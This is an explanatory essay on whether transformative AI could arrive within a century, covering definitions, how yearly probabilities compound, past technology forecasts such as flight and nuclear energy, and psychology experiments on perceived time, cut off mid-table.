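# Could transformative AI arrive within a century, and can intuition judge such a span?

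## What the question means and how chances add up over a century

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers think such AI could exist within a hundred years, and as of 2026 many expect it far sooner. People often feel that such a large change is too wild to be likely in so short a time. Whether to trust that feeling depends on the evidence about technology and growth, and on how well people can judge a span as long as a century.

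### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, for instance through its use in surveillance or autonomous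 weapons.

The bar for calling AI "transformative" is higher than most people assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also far larger than what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution". A technology can reorganise several industries and still fall well short of that scale, which is why *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels of societal transformation.

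Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, so it is defined by ability rather than effect. Exact definitions differ, sometimes by a lot. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split that into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and scored two models that are now old, GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition in its 2026 survey report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A system on sale to the public must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the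 cost of human labour. A well-educated adult could not do the work of both a very good tax lawyer and a very good structural engineer, so AI might meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues years before it met the institute's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to this whole family of definitions, arguing that human ability is not really general and that a focus on cognitive tasks leaves out physical ones such as moving about.

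AI could be transformative without being AGI. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological development enormously, even though it is poor at many other tasks. AGI might also fail to be transformative if few organisations manage to use it.

### Possibility, timing and effect

Arguments about AI over the next hundred years often fail to separate three questions. Do the laws of physics allow AI of this kind? If so, will anyone build it within a century? And if someone does, will the world change as much as it did after the industrial revolution?

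Transformative AI could be physically possible and still take a thousand years to arrive, so we can infer little about its timing from the fact that it is possible. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky regards AI that can automate scientific research as in a sense inevitable if progress continues, because human brains are numerous and seem to need no rare materials. He treats the date as a separate and much harder problem.

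AI's effect on the world is a separate question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. If they are right, better AI test scores will not settle these disputes.

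The chance of the full claim is the product of the chances of its parts, each conditional on the ones before it. For illustration, if someone gives a 95% chance that AGI is possible, a 70% chance that it arrives within a century if it is possible, and a 60% chance that its effect is as large as the industrial revolution's if it arrives, the chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 40%. A person can therefore be nearly certain that AGI is possible and fairly confident that it will arrive within a century, and still think the full claim is more likely false than true. The choice of term also matters. A forecast of transformative AI, by Karnofsky's short definition, already covers the effect, while a forecast of AGI covers only the ability, so the two are not interchangeable even when they give the same year.

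### A timeline is a spread of probability

People who work on these forecasts call them timelines. A timeline should give a probability to each year or period, but people usually quote it as a single date, which loses information. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027 in their scenario *AI 2027*. They later had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians, the years by which the chance reaches one half, were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median when the probabilities have a long tail of later years.

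In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord works through such a spread. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at that time, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, about twelve years away, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves roughly a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century. The thresholds are also blurred. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, where hikers can't tell exactly when they entered it but can all agree later that they are above it.

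"Within a century" is a cautious claim compared with recent forecasts. As of December 2026, much of the argument is about the next few years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how far AI is speeding up research at the company Anthropic. The study found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. The public cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Barring a deliberate slowdown,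 they now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Other evidence suggests slower progress. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey named 2050 for AGI, if it comes before 2100 at all, and Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

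### How small yearly chances add up

A yearly hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Take a hazard of 1%. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 0.37. The chance that the event happens at some point in the century is what remains:

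1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Each year's 1% chance applies only if the event hasn't happened in an earlier year, so a hundred of them can't be added to give 100%. At the same annual chance, the chance over ten years is just under 10%. The end date also matters. A century from 2026 ends in 2126, but forecasts for "this century" stop at 2100, and at 1% a year the chance by then is about 52%.

One can consistently say that transformative AI will almost certainly not arrive next year but will more likely than not arrive within a hundred years. A hazard of 0.7% a year is enough for an even chance over the century. Conversely, anyone who puts the chance over the whole century below 10% is committed to a yearly hazard of at most about 1 in 950, averaged over all hundred years, including the 2090s as well as next year.

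The 1% is only an illustration, though, chosen to make the arithmetic easy rather than measured. There is also no reason for the hazard to stay the same from year to year, since research builds on earlier research and the money and computing power behind it vary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of recent acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it covers. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Forethought presents it, also implies a changing hazard. He gave 28% to the rest of the current US presidential term, 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. Dividing each term's figure by the probability still left at that point gives a hazard that rises from 28% to 49%, then falls to 35%. Such a fall makes sense if another decade without success would suggest that current methods lack something important.

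If the hazard changes from year to year, we can simply multiply a hundred different yearly factors instead of a hundred equal ones. Uncertainty about the hazard itself is a bigger problem, because a single unknown fact can affect every year. Someone might think it equally likely that the hazard is 2% a year and that transformative AI is out of reach for a reason nobody has yet found. The average hazard for the first year is still 1%. But the chance over the century is 87% in the first case and zero in the second, which averages about 43%, compared with 63% for a steady hazard of 1%.

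### Repeated doubling

Several arguments about the coming century rest on exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period and so doubles at regular intervals. The table shows the growth of a quantity that starts at 1. The last two columns give the time needed to reach each value if the quantity doubles every year and if it grows by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

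| Doublings | Size | Doubling every year | Growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 year | 23 years |
| 5 | 32 | 5 years | 117 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 234 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 years | 469 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 years | 703 years |

Each doubling adds an amount equal to the quantity's size at that point, so nearly all of the growth comes at the end. After 20 of 30 doublings, the quantity is still only about a thousandth of its final size, and an observer who looks at its size rather than its growth rate sees little to worry about. Karnofsky gives the example of COVID-19 in January 2020, when cases and deaths were few, daily life felt normal, and the only alarming fact was how fast cases were growing. Only some people extrapolated from that growth to a global emergency. Such extrapolation requires a good reason to think the doubling will continue, and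 in the real world something always stops it eventually.

Slow exponential growth is easy to overlook in a different way. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember. Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* that this is why nothing special seems to be going on. Yet growth of 3% a year multiplies an economy about nineteenfold in a century.

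### The reaction that it is too wild

Karnofsky's series describes the reaction of many people, who grant that advanced AI may lead to a radically different future some day but expect it in 500, 1,000 or 10,000 years. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and put such AI "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands". Karnofsky quoted Ng in 2016 and thought he might be right about some forms of advanced AI, but could find no systematic argument for the view.

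An argument is not hard to supply. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only two changes of this size in the last 10,000 years, the average is one every 5,000 years, and that rate gives any particular century a chance of about 2%. In most centuries, someone who expected the next hundred years to resemble the last hundred would have been right. The weak point is the choice of 10,000 years as the period to count over. One of the two revolutions falls within the last 300, and a count that starts there gives a far higher rate. (Karnofsky's own answer is that every view of humanity's long-run future is wild, including the slow ones.)

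One suggested explanation for the reaction is that people learn to judge what is likely from events that play out over minutes, hours and days, such as a late bus or tomorrow's rain. They guess, see the result and adjust. No one gets that kind of correction for spans of a hundred years. Even professional forecasters mostly work with short spans, and Karnofsky contrasts his own forecasts over decades with weather forecasts over days and election forecasts over months, where a record of past successes and failures exists. If this explanation is right, people should misjudge long periods and repeated doubling even when the question has nothing to do with AI, and experiments can test that. The reaction could still be either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, because nobody has had practice judging centuries, including people who feel sure that AI will transform the world by 2126.

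## Flight and nuclear energy: how long-range technology forecasts turned out

No one lives long enough to learn from a series of hundred-year forecasts. But people have published predictions about technology for well over a century, and we can compare the old ones with what happened. Two of the best-known failures concern powered flight and nuclear energy. In each case, a leading scientist explained why hopes for the technology were misplaced, and other people achieved it within ten years. Because both scientists gave reasons, we can look for the error in their reasoning.

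### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his day, relied mainly on a law of scaling in *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901). Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2 × 2 × 2) but its wing area by only four (2 × 2), so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Small machines therefore fly more easily than large ones. Newcomb saw the same pattern in animals, where most fliers are insects and the largest is the condor, which struggles to take off after a heavy meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry "nothing heavier than an insect", and that inventors would need a new metal or a new force to carry a man.

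Newcomb made the case again in an essay for The Independent, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates to 22 October 1903 and which he later reprinted in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. This time he also argued that, because only speed keeps an aeroplane up, a pilot who slowed down to land would fall. He concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and called the proof "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact".

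Others were just as sure but offered much less argument. On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, failed on its launch over the Potomac River. Two days later, the New York Times ran an editorial headed *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" and predicted that a working machine would take one to ten million years.

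Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. That was 69 days after the editorial and eight weeks after Newcomb's essay. Their 1908 account in The Century magazine describes four flights, the first lasting 12 seconds and the last 59.

Newcomb's scaling law is correct, and the Wrights had run into it as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter, found that the bigger ones flew worse, and gave up. But the law only applies to copies of a single design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could get around it by changing the design as the machine grew, and Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true". After that, he could use the law to rule out only enlarged copies of a small machine, not large machines in general.

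Lift also grows with the square of a wing's speed through the air, as well as with its area, so a machine with twice the dimensions and eight times the weight can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that a wing could carry any weight if it moved fast enough. He gave the example of a flat plane ten feet square, which could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, and that speed made landing look hopeless to him. The Wrights used much larger, curved wings. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, three times the area in Newcomb's example. On their longest flight of 1903 they covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a twenty-mile-an-hour wind, or roughly 44 feet per second through the air. By the time Newcomb wrote that no inventor had a satisfactory plan for landing, the brothers had made and safely ended nearly a thousand glides in two months of 1902 alone.

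Newcomb was writing about long flights, so the 59-second flight does not contradict him. But by 1905 the Wrights were flying more than six miles at a time, using no new metal or new force, in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine.

### Wilbur Wright's own forecast

Wilbur Wright was building gliders, yet he forecast no better than an astronomer. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, which Aviation Quotations reproduces, he admitted that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. (In another version of the story, he said a thousand.) He added that the mistake had shocked him so much that he had avoided all predictions ever since.

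Wilbur Wright had good reason to be gloomy in 1901. That summer's glider lifted far less than he and his brother had calculated, and it turned the wrong way when they tried to steer it. They had designed it from published tables of air pressure, which they came to suspect were wrong. Recognised authorities differed by 50% even on the simplest quantity, the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat square foot. The brothers then built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of two and a half degrees. They later wrote that with those figures, designing the wings for their powered machine was "an easy matter".

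Unlike Newcomb, Wright had no argument that flight was impossible. His calculations had failed for a reason he didn't understand, and he took this as a sign that the solution was a long way off. In fact the main obstacle was bad data, which two people could replace fairly quickly. An engineer who doesn't know why something fails can infer little from the failure about how long the repair will take, even if it turns out to take a century.

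In July 1969, two people walked on the Moon, 66 years after the first powered flight at Kitty Hawk. Many people live longer than that. Just two years before the Kitty Hawk flight, one of the airplane's two inventors had expected powered flight to take another half century.

### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and knew as much about it as anyone alive, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that the hope of getting power from atoms was moonshine. The news went round the world within two days, as the Ashburton Guardian's wire report *Splitting the Atom* (1933) shows. Reports differ on whether he was speaking only of present means and knowledge or also said that useful control of atomic energy was unlikely ever to come.

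Rutherford had a sound physical reason for his remark. Physicists at his laboratory in Cambridge had recently split atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released more energy than the proton had carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so an accelerator has to drive the protons hard, and nearly all of them still miss. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article on these events, accelerating the protons takes far more energy than the splitting atoms give back. The physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) compares the idea of getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN laboratory, and calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context.

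Rutherford may not even have believed the stronger version. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy but deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. John Cockcroft, who had built the accelerator with Ernest Walton, wrote in *The Early Days of the Canadian and British Atomic Energy Projects* that Rutherford was sceptical throughout his years at the Cavendish Laboratory. Cockcroft's account is good evidence because he worked with Rutherford day to day, but if Rutherford was hiding his opinion, he would presumably have hidden it from colleagues too.

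Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in the London newspapers. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row soon afterwards when he saw a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them and they need no accelerator. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, and the number of neutrons could double with each round. After 80 rounds, a single neutron would have become about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so Rutherford's energy balance would no longer apply.

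The historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and found it much more confused than the common story, in which the expert was wrong and the outsider right. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed. His main example passed particles back and forth between carbon and beryllium and relied on a "dineutron", a pair of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. Each reaction in that scheme leads to only one more, so the number of reactions doesn't multiply. He also suggested that beryllium might release two neutrons for each one that struck it, but by Wellerstein's calculation that reaction uses up energy. Szilard discussed uranium in the patent, but not as a fuel. Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable in 1934 to dismiss the whole proposal.

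Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium, made a chain reaction possible. Chemists in Berlin discovered it at the end of 1938, a year after Rutherford's death. Szilard had already worked out what a chain reaction would need, but other physicists still had doubts. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page from If Anyone Builds It written for the debate over the dangers of AI, recounts that Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the chance of a chain reaction. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% is not remote. In December 1942, nine years after the moonshine speech, Fermi started the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago.

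Fermi's 10% was not necessarily a bad forecast. If someone gives ten projects a 10% chance each, one should succeed on average, so a single success doesn't show that the figure was too low. Newcomb's forecast can't be defended this way, because he claimed to have a proof.

### Arguing from physics that something is possible

Newcomb had a good argument against enlarging one kind of flying machine, and Rutherford had one against getting power from proton beams. People were wrong to treat these as arguments against flight or nuclear power in general, because showing that a goal is impossible requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

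This makes the positive argument easier to get right, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two examples. In 1903, the year of Newcomb's second essay, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket to reach space flew 41 years later. His reasoning rested on an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

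gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. To leave the Earth for good, a rocket needs to reach about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, which liquid hydrogen and oxygen can achieve, the rocket has to weigh about 16 times as much at the start as at the end, which is difficult but plausible. If the exhaust leaves at only 1 kilometre per second, closer to the speed from gunpowder, the ratio is about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore work out which fuels might work and which wouldn't decades before anyone could build the engine.

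Arthur C. Clarke, later famous for his science fiction, made a similar forecast for communications in 1945. He proposed that three satellites, evenly spaced about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, could relay radio and telephone signals across nearly the whole planet. A satellite at that height circles the Earth once a day, so it appears motionless from the ground. Epoch AI estimates that he made the forecast about 19 years before the technology existed.

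Neither calculation gave a date. Tsiolkovsky's equation would still have been true if nobody had paid for a large rocket until 2050, and Epoch AI concedes that this kind of argument is about whether a workable way to build something exists, not when anyone will do it.

### Lists of forecasts scored as a whole

The cases so far are all famous because their outcomes were striking. Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples to make a point, and that the picture might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Newcomb had already complained in 1901 that anyone who calls something impossible will hear the names of philosophers who said the same and were wrong. His counterexample is rarely cited as a lesson about experts. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists called the idea absurd and enthusiasts ridiculed them,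 but the scientists were right.

A fairer test is to score every prediction on a list. Wise (1976) did this in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* for predictions Americans made in those years about new technology and its effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all.

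Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. This is a reason to doubt the feeling that a large change is too wild to be likely. If "nothing much will happen" were a safe bet, predictions of no change should have been much more accurate. People also predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. A forecast of transformative AI covers both, so we should trust the part about effects less.

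The best-known list of this kind comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It contains a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. After the century ended, Albright had a panel of eight reviewers judge each item, as the futurist blog Hinesight describes, and discussed the results in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). According to Albright, the panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and more than 55 to 60% of the innovations had not occurred by the end of the century. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this work for Coefficient Giving and thought the scoring method reasonable.

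A hit rate just under half is poor for things that two leading forecasters called very likely, though it would be respectable for long shots. If "very likely" means 85%, about 85 of the hundred should have happened.

Forecasters expected too much of some technologies and too little of others. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, noted before the deadline that the world had no undersea colonies or ocean mines, and that automated department stores were feasible but unwanted. He argued that someone in the 1960s who extrapolated the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than arrived. The one great exception was electronics, where they would have expected too little. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko makes a similar point in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. He thinks technology forecasts are generally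 too optimistic, but mobile phones surprised even some of their developers, and people had earlier underestimated computers.

Albright concluded that forecasters should look for underlying technologies that have been improving steadily for a long time, especially where falling costs sustain the improvement by letting more people experiment. Computing fits that description very well, while undersea colonies never did. This gives some support to AI forecasts based on trends in computing power, although a steady trend in computing power doesn't show what people will be able to make with it.

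Measured accuracy also depends on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong. Hinesight's author and his colleagues put their own accuracy at about 67%, but he found it sobering to reread Albright's study, which used an independent panel.

### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Yes-or-no predictions are a crude test of forecasters, who get no credit for being unsure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues have scored a rarer set of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, that gave probabilities for events in world politics up to 25 years ahead. They covered slow-moving matters such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat well-informed generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders.

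Experts look better here than in Wise's study, since some of them did know something useful about a time decades away. But the forecasts covered subjects where little changes in most years, and a forecaster can do well on these by knowing how rarely changes happen. There is no comparable record for the invention of machines that can do most human work.

Evidence of this quality is scarce. In his 2019 review of long-range forecasting, Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts over ten years or more that anyone could score properly, and he found very few. Most were too vague to mark right or wrong, or came without a probability, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecaster was nearly certain or just guessing. For a span of a hundred years there is hardly anything to score. Even Kahn and Wiener were looking only 33 years ahead. (Scored forecasts of recent AI progress do exist, but they cover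 a few years at most.)

### Fusion power and early promises about AI

Newcomb and Rutherford were too pessimistic, but other forecasters have been too optimistic, as with fusion power. In fusion, light nuclei join together and release energy, as they do in the Sun. Physics clearly allows it, and by 1952 the hydrogen bomb had shown that people could set it off on Earth. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In December 2022, an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to it, though still far less than the lasers drew from the grid. More than seventy years after Bhabha's forecast, no fusion plant sells electricity. His date was far too early, even though the physics was right, and Tsiolkovsky's rockets might have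 been delayed in the same way.

Some optimists extrapolated trends well beyond a single technology. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling at a regular rate, and he based a general "Law of Acceleration" on this pattern. He later extended the law to human thought, as Fisher and Severini recount, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

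AI has also had famous forecasting failures. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon went further, predicting that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

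Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI forecasting to test a conclusion people often draw from such cases, that AI is always said to be just around the corner and today's forecasts are more of the same. Karnofsky quotes his findings in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, but even for those years people have "commonly exaggerated" what some of the best-known predictions implied. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the earlier failures had made them cautious. Excitement rose again in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial tasks.

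The organisers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where AI research got its name, wrote in their proposal that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a summer. That was optimistic, but people sometimes exaggerate it by saying that the organisers expected to solve the whole problem in that time.

Karnofsky concludes that there was one period of inflated expectations about human-level AI rather than a long series of them, and that this gives little reason to demand extraordinary proof for careful forecasts today. He was defending his own forecasts and, as he discloses, was co-chief executive of the organisation that published Muehlhauser's review. Still, he is right that the number of periods matters, because one cluster of bad forecasts by a small group of colleagues is much weaker evidence against today's forecasts than five independent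 waves would be. Muehlhauser guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantial early critic of AI, would have persuaded him at the time, but acknowledges that he can't be confident of this in hindsight.

Past hype was used as an argument against flight before it was used against AI. Newcomb wrote that people almost never solve a problem on which their predecessors have worked in vain, unless they discover something those predecessors had no idea of. In 1903 flight seemed to be such a problem. The Wrights recalled that between 1885 and 1900 there had been great activity and high hopes that the age of flying was near. Then Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a machine funded by the French government failed, and two leading glider pilots died in experiments. The public came to class believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion machines. Flight succeeded soon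 after this wave of hype and disappointment. Fusion has been through a similar wave but has not yet produced a power plant, so a history of broken promises is consistent with both success and continued failure.

### How much an expert's opinion should move us

Suppose, for illustration, that experts doubt 60% of the technologies that fail to arrive within some period and 50% of those that do arrive, and that they promise the rest. Someone who starts out giving a technology an even chance of arriving should then lower that to about 45% if experts doubt it, or raise it to about 56% if they promise it. With a record like this, expert opinion is worth having but shouldn't change anyone's estimate very much.

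The reasons behind an opinion can count for much more than the opinion itself. A reader of Newcomb's essay could have noticed, without knowing any aeronautics, that he had ruled out only enlarged copies of a single design. A reader of Tsiolkovsky could have checked the logarithm in his rocket equation. When someone says today that AI could never do the work of a scientist, or that it certainly will by 2035, it makes sense to ask which methods the argument covers and whether it gives any grounds for the date. Simon's forecasts gave both a level of ability and a deadline, and when machines missed the deadline, that didn't settle whether they could ever reach that level.

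## How long a century feels: experiments on perceived time

Evolutionary biology offers one reason to distrust the feeling that transformative AI is too wild to arrive by 2126. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection fitted human brains to events that take seconds, minutes, years or at most decades. He was defending Darwin's theory by explaining why people find it so hard to believe what small changes can add up to over millions of years. Our ancestors lived for a few decades and had to judge risks such as drowning in a river or provoking a buffalo, so they had no use for a sense of a million years.

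In one of Dawkins's examples, someone crosses a road every day for half a million years. Suppose, for illustration, that each crossing carries a one in ten million chance of a fatal accident. The total risk over 70 years is about 0.3%, which most people would ignore. But half a million years includes more than 180 million crossings, and one of them would almost certainly be fatal. Dawkins thought that creatures with such long lives would be afraid of roads, and that our sense of risk suits "a lifetime of less than one century". In *Why the universe seems so strange* (2005), a talk mostly about size and speed, he called the range of things we find natural "Middle World" and said we don't live long enough to be good at judging very improbable events.

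This explanation of the difficulty is a hypothesis, and Dawkins gave no measurements for it. It is also unclear whether a century is long enough for it to apply. In his preface he puts the limit at decades, but in a later chapter he places a human lifetime near the middle of the range of times we can imagine, which would put a hundred years well within it. Lack of practice with such spans, rather than evolution, could also produce the same mistakes. Experiments can't easily separate these two explanations, but they can measure how people perceive long periods.

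### Measuring the length of a delay

Much of the evidence comes from research on impatience. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much extra they would want in return for waiting to collect a $15 lottery prize. They wanted another $15 to wait three months and another $45 to wait a year. Those answers imply annual interest rates of 277% and 139%, so people seemed more patient over the longer wait. They may have had a particularly strong desire for immediate money, or a year may not have felt four times as long as three months.

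Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, tested the second idea by asking people to mark how long various future delays felt on a line from "very short" to "very long". Felt length grew more slowly than calendar length, and a curve that flattens out fitted the marks better than a straight line. Changing the labels at the ends made no difference. But the line's limited length could have created the pattern, because anyone who places one year two-thirds of the way along has no room to place three years at three times the distance.

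Two of the same researchers dealt with this problem in a second experiment. Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, gave 66 students at the University of Pennsylvania a bar on a computer screen that they could make as long as they liked. If the bar ran off the screen, a scroll bar appeared. The students set its length for twelve periods, all starting that day and lasting from 3 to 36 months, in random order. The researchers converted millimetres into "felt months" by counting the average bar for three months as three months. The best-fitting curve was:

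felt length = 1.05 × (calendar months)^0.72

Felt length was still compressed when the line had no end. The exponent was 0.72, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean that felt length grew in proportion to actual time. On this curve, a year feels about 2.7 times as long as three months, instead of four times, and three years feels about six times as long as three months, instead of twelve.

The students also said how much they would want for waiting to receive a $75 gift certificate. Measured in calendar time, their annual discount rate (the interest they required) fell from 119% for a three-month wait to 41% for a three-year wait. When Kim and Zauberman used each student's own felt time instead, the rate fell only from 75% to 53%. Felt length accounted for most of the apparent change in patience, which suggests the bars reflected something people use when they decide.

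However, felt length is not very stable. In another experiment that Kim and Zauberman describe, heterosexual men who had just rated photographs of lingerie models judged future periods to be longer than did men who had rated landscapes. Kim (2010) found in *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers' Time-Related Decisions* that the tempo of a sound, the distance to a place and people's beliefs about how long they would live could all change how long a future period felt.

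The way a period is stated also affects how long it feels. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date delay effect*, thought that earlier rating scales had methodological weaknesses, so they asked people to choose quickly which of two periods was shorter or longer, with one given as a date and the other as a number of days. People tended to see the date as closer. In the first experiment, with 140 participants, a delay stated in days felt equal to a date when it was only about 83% as long. In the second, with 80 participants, the figure was 93%. If the effect holds for much longer periods, "by 2126" should feel sooner than "within a hundred years", although the two currently mean the same thing.

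### Extending the curve to a century

The longest delay in Kim and Zauberman's experiment was three years, and a century is 33 times as long. To estimate how long a century feels, we have to extend the curve far past the data, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve we choose. Zauberman and colleagues had found that a power curve, like the formula above, and a logarithmic curve both fitted better than a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of a long period adds the same amount to its felt length.

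The table compares a power curve, which uses the students' exponent of 0.72, with the logarithmic curve ln(1 + months ÷ 11). The 11 was chosen so that three years feels about six times as long as three months, as it does on the power curve. Both columns show felt length as a multiple of the felt length of one year.

| Calendar length | Felt length, power curve | Felt length, logarithmic curve |
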